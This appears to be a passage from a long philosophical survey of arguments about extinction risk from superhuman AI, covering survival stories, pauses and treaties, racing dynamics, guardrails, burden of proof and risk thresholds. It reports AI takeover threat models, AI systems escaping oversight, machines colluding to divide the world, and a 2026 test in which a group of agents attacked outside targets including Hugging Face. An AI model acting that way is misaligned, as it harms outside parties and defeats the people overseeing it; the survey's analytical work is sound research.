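Suppose there are five checkpoints, and that at each one people have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the AI. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that it gets past all five is

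0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that rivalry between companies or governments becomes so intense that nobody stops at any of them. The overall chance is then just over 10 per cent, and adding more checkpoints hardly lowers it. The same pressure that persuades people to build a dangerous machine could also persuade them to automate its supply of power and chips.

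### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

A checkpoint helps only if people can see they have reached it. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, when a person or a group acting together uses means of destruction they control, as in a nuclear war. An accumulative catastrophe develops as many connected systems slowly become more fragile, until a shock they would once have survived brings them down.

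Vredenburgh's example is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked robust until reserves had fallen too far. No bank planned the crash or could have caused it alone.

AI could create the same kind of weakness without being superhuman. If a country's electricity, payments and food deliveries each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious breakdown in any given year, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is one in a million. But if all three services rely on the same AI model, and a fault in that model would stop them all, the chance could be as high as 1 per cent. This risk does not require the model to have goals, so it does not depend on whether orthogonality and instrumental convergence are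 true.

Vredenburgh uses this to criticise the idea that people would be safe if AI stopped improving. Cappelen and colleagues answer that, on their definition, AI that stops improving is still dangerous if it is powerful enough to cause extinction over hundreds of years. This solves the problem for their framework but not for Russell's dilemma, since a proof that AI would never reach human level would not show that we are safe from millions of mediocre systems running hospitals, markets and armies.

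It is much less clear that an accumulating catastrophe would kill everyone. RAND's findings suggest that even a global collapse would leave scattered survivors, and some would probably recover if no AI pursued them. The more natural outcome is a permanent loss of autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to influence them, and finally lose any realistic way of taking them back. They stress that delegation alone doesn't cause this loss, since people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems they use.

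Vredenburgh would also count a future in which competition with AI left people alive but with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such a state would last. They ask why an AI that wanted resources badly enough to reduce people to bare subsistence would stop there. They add that slow and sudden catastrophes can combine, since AI systems might gather power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once.

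The gradual kind calls for different precautions. An off switch is no use against a weakness spread across thousands of institutions, and there may be no early accident to alert anyone. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to see whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. A regulator could ask a hospital or an electricity company to show that it can operate for a week with its AI systems switched off.

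## Ways to survive that need neither a proof nor a solution

People might survive superhuman AI without proving it impossible or learning to control it. Governments could ban it, engineers could build machines that have no goals, or rival AI systems could restrain one another. But premise 4 of the argument allows only two ways to show that AI will not kill everyone. If another way were reliable enough, premise 4 would be false, and a sceptic could call the risk negligible without answering Russell.

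### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people could build such AI, but they ban the research.
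- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful AI does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

The technical plateau is Russell's first way out, and oversight is a form of control. Alignment in this sense requires little. People could survive an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, or one that left Earth to explore space, even if it obeyed no one and did not share human values. That would be an exception to premise 4, because people would be safe from a machine they could not control.

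Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this safety would last. If a laboratory built a brilliant machine that flew away and ignored everyone, its engineers would try to build another that they could use. A machine that stayed on Earth to do mathematics could still compete with people for resources.

To put a number on the danger, Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a threat gets through only where the holes line up. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight save humanity, each on the assumption that the layers before it have failed. The chance that humanity is destroyed is then

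(1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, the result is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 per cent. The table gives this and four other cases from the paper.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
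| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 1 per cent in the worked example, which counted only extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also count a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices.

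Small disagreements about each layer compound into enormous ones about the total risk. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of working and arrives at a risk 6,561 times smaller. Cappelen and colleagues think such optimism is inappropriate given the difficulties facing each story. They also point out that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that one of the two kinds of plateau will occur needs 75 per cent confidence in the remaining layers to bring the risk down to 5 per cent.

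A sceptic could reach a one in a million risk of extinction by combining several fairly confident answers, as in the worked example. Four layers that each worked about 97 per cent of the time would be enough. But for oversight, this means a 97 per cent chance of catching and disabling extremely powerful, hostile AI in a world that failed both to ban it and to align it. Such a world has probably been careless, which is a reason to expect poor oversight too.

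### Is the list complete?

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, objects that humanity might survive in a way not on the list. Multiplying the four chances of failure would then overestimate the danger, so the result is only an upper bound. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile and beyond anyone's control, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues classed this as a limiting case of oversight, but people in such a world might not be overseeing anything.

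Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "anything else" would complete the list without improving the estimate, because nobody can judge how likely a story is without some idea of what happens in it. He suggests combining this method with the traditional one, which adds up ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. The traditional method can miss dangers, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. If someone's lower bound were higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

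In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons she might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. She could miss it for a reason not on the list, but that would be unusual. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen a species survive superhuman AI.

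Still, an incomplete list does not help the sceptic much. Suppose humanity would survive in some overlooked way 20 per cent of the time when all four layers fail. The moderate optimist's estimate of extinction risk then falls from 6.25 per cent to 5 per cent. To lower it to one in a million, the overlooked way would have to work more than 99.998 per cent of the time, and anyone who knew of something that reliable would presumably have listed it.

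### Bans and pauses

A permanent, worldwide ban would technically satisfy Russell's dilemma, since people would never build superhuman AI even if they could. A sceptic who dismisses the risk on this basis must be confident that governments will agree on a ban, that everyone will obey it, and that it will last. That confidence tends to undermine itself, because governments ban things they consider dangerous. If everyone called the risk negligible because they expected a ban, governments would not impose one.

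Most proposals are for a temporary ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want governments to forbid developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The scientific condition is Russell's second way out, made a requirement for lifting the ban. The demand for public support goes further, because people might reject superintelligence even if scientists knew how to control it, for instance if it would leave them without work.

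In 2023, two campaigners, Barten and Meindertsma, argued for a similar pause. They wanted governments to forbid any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, a limit that developers passed long ago. Developers would not be allowed to build systems that might escape control until somebody had "decisively solved" alignment and dealt with other problems, such as how to combine the conflicting values of different societies. A pause like this would give researchers time to find a solution, but if they never found one, it would have to become a permanent ban.

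MIRI's technical governance team has worked out what enforcement might involve. In their draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with rules based on how many elementary calculations it takes to train a model:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many.
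- Training that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Limits on computing power would not be enough alone, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, then after ten years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took about 1,000 times as much. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well. Research is much harder to police than a warehouse of chips, since a new algorithm may exist only in somebody's notebook.

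They think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. Deciding what to ban is also difficult, according to Cappelen and colleagues. A rule that allowed existing systems but not human-level AI would have an unclear boundary, while a ban on all machine learning would be clearer but much harder to win support for.

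Accidents might create the missing political will. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But small accidents persuade few people, and accidents large enough to persuade everyone are less likely to happen in time. People would also have to blame AI itself rather than a fault that engineers can fix. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them. Even in the successful examples, the restraint hasn't lasted a thousand years.

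Safety research could therefore make extinction more likely if it prevents an accident that would have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the device and destroys humanity. They think campaigners should prepare to make use of accidents, though they do not conclude that anyone should cause them. Preventing a particular accident will usually still be right, because the accident would certainly kill people and might not lead to a ban.

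The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment from rapid automation could also cause enough unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such unrest has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them, though an old law inspired by worries about automation still forbids drivers in New Jersey to pump their own petrol. Unrest also tends to stay within national borders, and American workers have little influence over Chinese policy.

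### Calls from inside the industry

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In 2023 he had dismissed a pause, thinking models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face, during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

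Amodei proposes three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

How much extra time helps depends on how hard alignment is. If researchers have a 10 per cent chance of solving it in any given year, their chance of success is about 27 per cent within three years and 41 per cent within five. Two more years would help a good deal but still leave failure more likely than success. If the problem has no solution, extra time only postpones the danger.

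In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes safe AI is possible. He instead proposes laws that would require audits and limit how far AI may improve itself without human involvement. His plan therefore relies on the second way out and tries to give it more time.

The rest of the industry partly supported Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow down. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Others doubted that the companies should set their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing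 to sell shares to the public. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10 per cent.

On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside evaluators could still catch dangerous behaviour early, but a voluntary accord cannot hold back a company that decides to leave it.

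### Why nobody wants to stop first

Each developer may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026, wrote that many of his former colleagues felt trapped, because less careful people would take over if their companies stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

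In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. They then revise the payoffs, arguing that racing together is more dangerous than its supporters assume, because haste leaves less time for safety work and may provoke a war. Winning is also worth less, since a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the leader gained a decisive advantage. The table shows the payoffs to one country, where higher numbers are better.

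| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races, usual view | 4 | 2 |
| Country races, revised view | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. On the revised payoffs, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. A government worried that its rival might race would therefore still race.

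Their better argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if the country races, but only 50 per cent likely to race if the country holds back. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, and holding back is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If holding back lowered the rival's chance of racing only to 70 per cent, holding back would be worth 0.9, and the country would race. The numbers are only illustrative, but this effect on the rival may be why Scher and colleagues give so much attention to inspections, which let each side see whether the other is holding back.

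The incentives also depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If leaders believed that a race would probably kill everyone, they would rather lose it than take part. If the payoff for racing together were −1, a country would never gain by racing. Agreement on a ban is therefore easiest among people who already accept a stronger claim than Russell's conclusion.

Rivals could instead try to stop one another by force. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay progress but probably could not stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. If sabotage stopped working, states would have to threaten missile strikes, and a mistaken belief about what was inside a building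 could start a nuclear war.

### AI without goals of its own

The argument from instrumental convergence applies only to machines that pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants researchers to build one that doesn't. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it, but not act in it. If a doctor asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system would give a probability, and it would have no goal that depended on whether anyone took the drug. It could surpass human scientists in knowledge without having aims that conflicted with theirs.

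This is closer to a proposed solution to the control problem than a way around it. Bostrom's motivation selection means shaping a machine's goals, and Bengio's version is to make sure it has none. Engineers would still have to know they had succeeded, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can yet look inside a large model and say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Rewarding a machine for accurate predictions also carries a risk, because a prediction can make itself come true. If people believed a forecast that a bank would fail, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure. A machine that learned to favor such forecasts would have acquired something like a goal.

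People could also supply the goals that Scientist AI lacks. A company could ask the system which action would most increase its profits, connect the answer to a program that carried it out, and repeat. Together, the system and the program would pursue profit as steadily as any agent. Someone with worse intentions could ask how to make a disease more contagious. Scientist AI would therefore need rules about who could use it and what it would answer, even if it had no goals of its own.

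Bengio and his colleagues expect that others may build agents anyway, so they suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent took an important action, the system would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This is a form of oversight, so it belongs with the second way out. A guardrail with no aims of its own would have no reason to conspire with the agent it was checking.

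Commercial pressure is the main obstacle to relying on such systems alone. Companies are investing heavily in agents because most customers want AI to do the work rather than advise them on it. Cappelen and colleagues add that an effective AI employee has to pursue its company's success, often at the expense of other companies, so developers will deliberately give it goals that bring it into conflict with some people. Scientist AI could replace agents only if it were almost as profitable or governments restricted agents. A law against agents would face the same difficulties as a ban on superintelligence and be harder to enforce, because a few lines of ordinary code can turn a system that answers questions into one that acts.

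### AI systems that check one another

Dung's scenario of many superhuman machines more genuinely escapes the dilemma. Nobody has proved that AI will stay below human level, and nobody controls the machines, but humanity survives because no machine is strong enough to defeat all the others. Dung compares this to the human world, where no individual has ever been able to destroy everyone and large groups with that aim struggle to organise.

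In a friendlier version, some of the machines are aligned and protect people from the rest. Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this as a fifth survival story. It resembles scalable oversight, a research programme in which people use AI systems they trust to test and supervise more capable ones. This control by proxy succeeds only if the first machine in the chain is trustworthy and each machine can judge a more capable successor.

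Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to compare having many superhuman AIs with having one. Suppose any superhuman AI has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 60 per cent chance of survival. If there are many, about 60 per cent of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones will secure about 60 per cent of the world's resources. People would then survive and keep a good share, which most would prefer to risking everything on one AI.

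The model is too optimistic, as its authors recognise. The machines might fight instead of bargaining, and people could die in the fighting even if their side won. A hostile minority might easily destroy humanity, since one successful plague would be enough. Alignment might also make a machine less capable, in which case humanity's side would have the weaker machines.

The machines' loyalties will also not be independent. If ten developers each had a separate 60 per cent chance of building an aligned machine, the chance that all ten would fail would be only about one in 10,000. But developers copy one another's methods. If they all use the same one, they may all fail together, and the chance of having no aligned machine rises to nearly 40 per cent. A balance of power needs machines that differ in origin and aims, but the market tends to produce millions of copies of a few successful models.

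Hostile machines would also have to find it hard to cooperate. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is discouraging because Amodei describes the agents as behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves so the group could succeed. They were working on a shared task, so we can learn little from the attack about how agents from rival companies would treat one another. But machines can exchange information much faster than people, and two of them might agree to divide the world between themselves, leaving nothing for anyone else.

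Even a stable balance of power among machines would protect people only by accident. Small countries between rival empires have sometimes flourished and sometimes been partitioned. If none of the machines cares about people, people would have no say in whether they survive. Their survival would depend on whether destroying them would give any machine an advantage over its rivals.

### Resilience and "normal technology"

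In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades because people had to reorganise their work and institutions around them. They expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safe devices, and they reject the picture of a single contest between humanity and a superintelligence. To that extent their view is an optimistic version of the second way out, in which control is a collection of ordinary practices rather than a single solution.

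*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which they wrote with Bommasani, accepts that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. It also takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but doesn't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. It argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations can change, and that governments should use the time this gives them to reform institutions. It calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

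Slow adoption protects people from AI that needs their permission. A hospital may take ten years to let a machine prescribe drugs, and its managers can change their minds during that time. But an AI that had escaped its developers would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The internet takeover that Amodei fears would spread through computers that are already online, and a machine that improved itself inside a laboratory could become dangerous before the public had heard of it.

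Resilience reduces the damage after control has failed. Hospitals could keep the equipment and staff to manage without AI, cities could store food, and public health agencies could detect new diseases sooner and make vaccines faster. These measures also help against terrorists, natural epidemics and ordinary software faults, so they are worth having even if superhuman AI never arrives. Rival countries don't need to trust one another to adopt them, since each can protect itself.

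In the worked example, resilience lowers *r*, the chance that everyone dies if people lose control. If resilience cut *r* from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the risk of extinction would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That would be a huge achievement, but the risk would still be 1,000 times the one in a million that a sceptic needs.

It would be hard to get much further against an opponent that adapts. Engineers can design a power grid to survive storms because storms do not adapt to its design, whereas a superhuman AI could plan around every defence it knew about. Well-supplied refuges in remote places could still make extinction less likely, because RAND found that an engineered disease would have to reach isolated communities to kill everyone. But refuges would offer little lasting protection against the greenhouse gases that RAND also studied.

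## Who has to prove what, and how small a risk may be ignored

A sceptic with no solution to the control problem can still object that finding one isn't the sceptic's job. The philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody can disprove this, but the person making the claim has to support it. The sceptic says that Stuart Russell reverses this burden of proof when he names two things that nobody has shown and treats the lack of proof as evidence of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence and would not feel obliged to refute them.

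This complaint succeeds against anyone who thinks extinction is likely merely because nobody has ruled it out, but it has less force against the weak conclusion. People dismiss the teapot because they have good evidence against it. They know that teapots are made on Earth and that nobody has sent one into space. If several of the world's richest companies were building rockets to put a teapot there, people would need a stronger argument to dismiss it.

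Calling the risk negligible is also a claim. Someone who is merely unconvinced that the risk is serious has nothing to prove, but someone who says it is below one in a million needs a reason for that number.

### Builders and bystanders

Russell's own reply is that a developer should have to show, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strict threshold. He argued this in a talk in Munich in January 2026, which Koch describes in *Germansplaining*. Regulators already treat reactors and medicines this way. A drug company can't sell a pill just because nobody has proved it poisonous, and an official can refuse to license a reactor without believing that it will melt down.

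"Burden of proof" has two meanings here. In an argument about what is true, the burden falls on whoever makes the claim. When someone wants to do something dangerous, it usually falls on them. The teapot concerns only the first meaning, since it puts nobody at risk. But the second meaning supports Russell less than he may want, because it puts the burden on the companies building AI, not on a critic who builds nothing and merely doubts that the machines will kill anyone.

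AI resembles reactors and aircraft in that most of the people at risk have not agreed to the risk, while the companies profit from going ahead and know far more about their products than outsiders do. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell told Whitworth in an interview that a future with superhuman AI is like the whole world boarding an untested plane that never lands and has to work perfectly forever.

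It fails in others, because everyone agrees that reactors can melt down and aircraft can crash, whereas the sceptic disputes that AI could cause extinction at all. Nobody asked the inventors of the telephone to prove that it would not end civilisation. Developers therefore have to prove that their systems are safe only if there is some initial evidence of danger, though that evidence need not be strong. A plausible way for things to go wrong, together with incidents like the one in July 2026, seems enough to justify asking for proof.

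Engineers know what a safe aircraft is, and they can estimate how often it will fail from the failure rates of its parts and the record of millions of flights. A large AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and nobody can collect statistics on human extinctions. A developer might be unable to prove that its system was safe even if it was, in which case a demand for proof would amount to a ban. Supporters of a ban may welcome that, but they should argue openly for a ban instead of presenting it as a demand for proof.

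Developers bear the burden of proof only if a government requires them to. According to Fortune, Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that investors would replace any who did so alone. One of these company heads told him that governments would not regulate effectively without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

### Moving the burden to the optimists

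Cappelen and colleagues shift the burden of proof deliberately. They write that asking for survival stories "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics", who must explain how humanity survives instead of only criticizing arguments for doom. Their explanations may be just as speculative as accounts of how AI might destroy humanity, which naturally draw that objection. Vredenburgh approves of the shift because confident people then have to spell out their assumptions about governments and companies as well as machines.

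We can test whether this is fair by applying it to a danger that hardly anyone fears, an alien invasion. Humanity survives if no aliens come, if they are friendly, or if people can fight them off. Giving each story a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, puts the risk of destruction at 12.5 per cent. That result is absurd because the 50 per cent figure is wrong, not because the question is unfair. No aliens have arrived in all of recorded history, so a sceptic can be almost certain of the first story and say why.

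The method is therefore fair as long as sceptics may be as confident as their evidence allows. It becomes unfair if its users treat 50 per cent as a neutral starting point or dismiss high confidence as unreasonable without an argument. Svarc suggests holding Cappelen and colleagues to a demanding standard, under which their challenges must show that nobody could reasonably give any of the survival stories a 90 per cent chance. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that their challenges to alignment only lower its probability and do not prove that it will fail. That is enough to put pressure on someone who is nearly certain of survival, but not to show that the strong optimist in their table is irrational.

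### Precaution, one step at a time

Some people would settle the matter with the precautionary principle, which says roughly that decision-makers should not choose policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the principle appeals partly because people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. Supporters therefore say that uncertainty must not be an excuse for doing nothing.

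Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would lead to a ban on dangerous AI, or even permit one. Drawing on Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, she points out that it does not tell decision-makers whether to judge each choice separately or a whole series together. Suppose a government will not accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and that each new AI model adds a chance of 0.01 per cent. Each model is then a hundred times below the limit, and it might improve medicine or public services, so the government approves it. After 200 models the total risk is

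1 − 0.9999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 per cent, twice what the government was willing to accept. It never made a decision that broke its own rule. Nor does it help to watch for the model that crosses the line, because the line is usually vague and one more model never seems to make the difference. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge one step at a time, as they have tended to do with climate change.

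Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but they think an ideal decision-maker could avoid it. Each year of development makes AI harder to remove from the economy and so makes further development more likely. A careful government would count that effect against allowing development this year. The total risk must also pass the limit at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when, and a ban is due then.

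This answers the problem in theory. In practice, somebody has to keep the running total, much as a country might keep a carbon budget, and rival companies and countries would have to share it. The principle can also count against a ban on AI. I. J. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and a ban might leave people without the AI that could have stopped a plague. If building AI and banning it both carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, the principle forbids both, and people have to compare the risks after all.

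### How small is small enough?

Russell has proposed numbers for the limit. He told Whitworth that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He did not give a time period for the extinction figure, but he did in testimony on 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparable to the background risk from asteroids.

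The time unit makes a large difference. One in 100 million per year comes to one in a million over a century, the figure the worked example used for "negligible". In Munich, Russell compared the one in 100 million with the one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge, and concluded that they were off by a factor of ten million. But his limit is a yearly rate, and the one in ten is a total. Spread over a decade, one in ten is about 1 per cent a year, which is still a million times his limit. Spread over a century, it is still about 100,000 times his limit.

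Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year is a judgement about what people would tolerate, and counting expected deaths could justify a stricter or a looser one. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many. Keeping expected deaths equal to those allowed from meltdowns would require a limit of roughly one in eight trillion per year, so Russell's looks lenient. But a one in 100 million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, far fewer than people accept from cars, so someone who counted only expected deaths might allow a much higher risk. Most people would object that extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, because nobody would be left to recover.

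Narayanan and Kapoor indirectly give a much looser benchmark. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15 per cent estimate of catastrophe techno-optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which suggests a threshold of about one in 7,000. They do not offer this figure as an acceptable risk, but it shows how much people can differ in what they mean by words like "optimist" and "negligible". NDTV reported that Russell asked governments at an international summit in 2026 to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence, which would at least make such differences visible.

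Setting a limit is easier than showing that a system meets it. Testers relying on trials alone would need about 300 million without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in 100 million. Engineers can make such claims about reactors only because they understand how reactors fail. Russell acknowledged in his testimony that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how AI systems work. He sees this as a reason not to make them more capable, while his critics see it as a reason to stop quoting percentages.

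### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for a probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the danger from a huge asteroid that nobody has ever observed, because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics of an impact. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how technology and governments develop, so they must rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

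Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for calculating such figures.

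A good track record would not show whose estimates of very small risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, even for events with a one in a million chance. Judges would need about 100 million forecasts to tell reliably that the first forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one in a million risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. Under the first rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is also unlimited, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

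Asking AI systems doesn't help much either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question. Letting them reason for longer barely changed their estimates but made them less certain. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their similar answers reflect the human debate more than they add new opinions.

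Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining Cappelen and colleagues' calculation. Economists since Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes have distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't or where no odds exist. Grossi argues that AI belongs largely with uncertainty, and he shows how little it takes to change the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent, which gave each of the four layers of protection a 50 per cent chance:

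- Suppose half the methods of oversight rely on AI that is itself aligned. Those methods are useless if alignment has failed, so the last layer works only 25 per cent of the time and the risk rises to about 9.4 per cent.
- Suppose instead that there are four further ways to survive that nobody has thought of, each with a 50 per cent chance. The risk falls to 0.39 per cent.

Nobody knows how many such ways there are, so Grossi doubts that anyone can give even a range. The layers may also affect one another. He suggests that after accidents such as Chernobyl, reactor research slowed and people kept using older, less safe designs. Similarly, a failed attempt to ban AI could leave people with outdated methods for overseeing the AI that somebody built anyway.

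These are strong reasons to distrust anyone who says "10 per cent" as though they had measured it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a laboratory, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But the same reasons do not help a sceptic who calls the risk negligible, because that sceptic is also giving a number, and a very precise one, with no better record or theory behind it.

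Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof is not equal. They argue that people who want governments to restrict AI have to justify their risk estimates, because a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious principle, but it also applies to AI developers. A company that builds superhuman AI exposes everyone to a danger on the basis of its own controversial belief that the danger is small. Russell complains that developers are doing this "without asking us".

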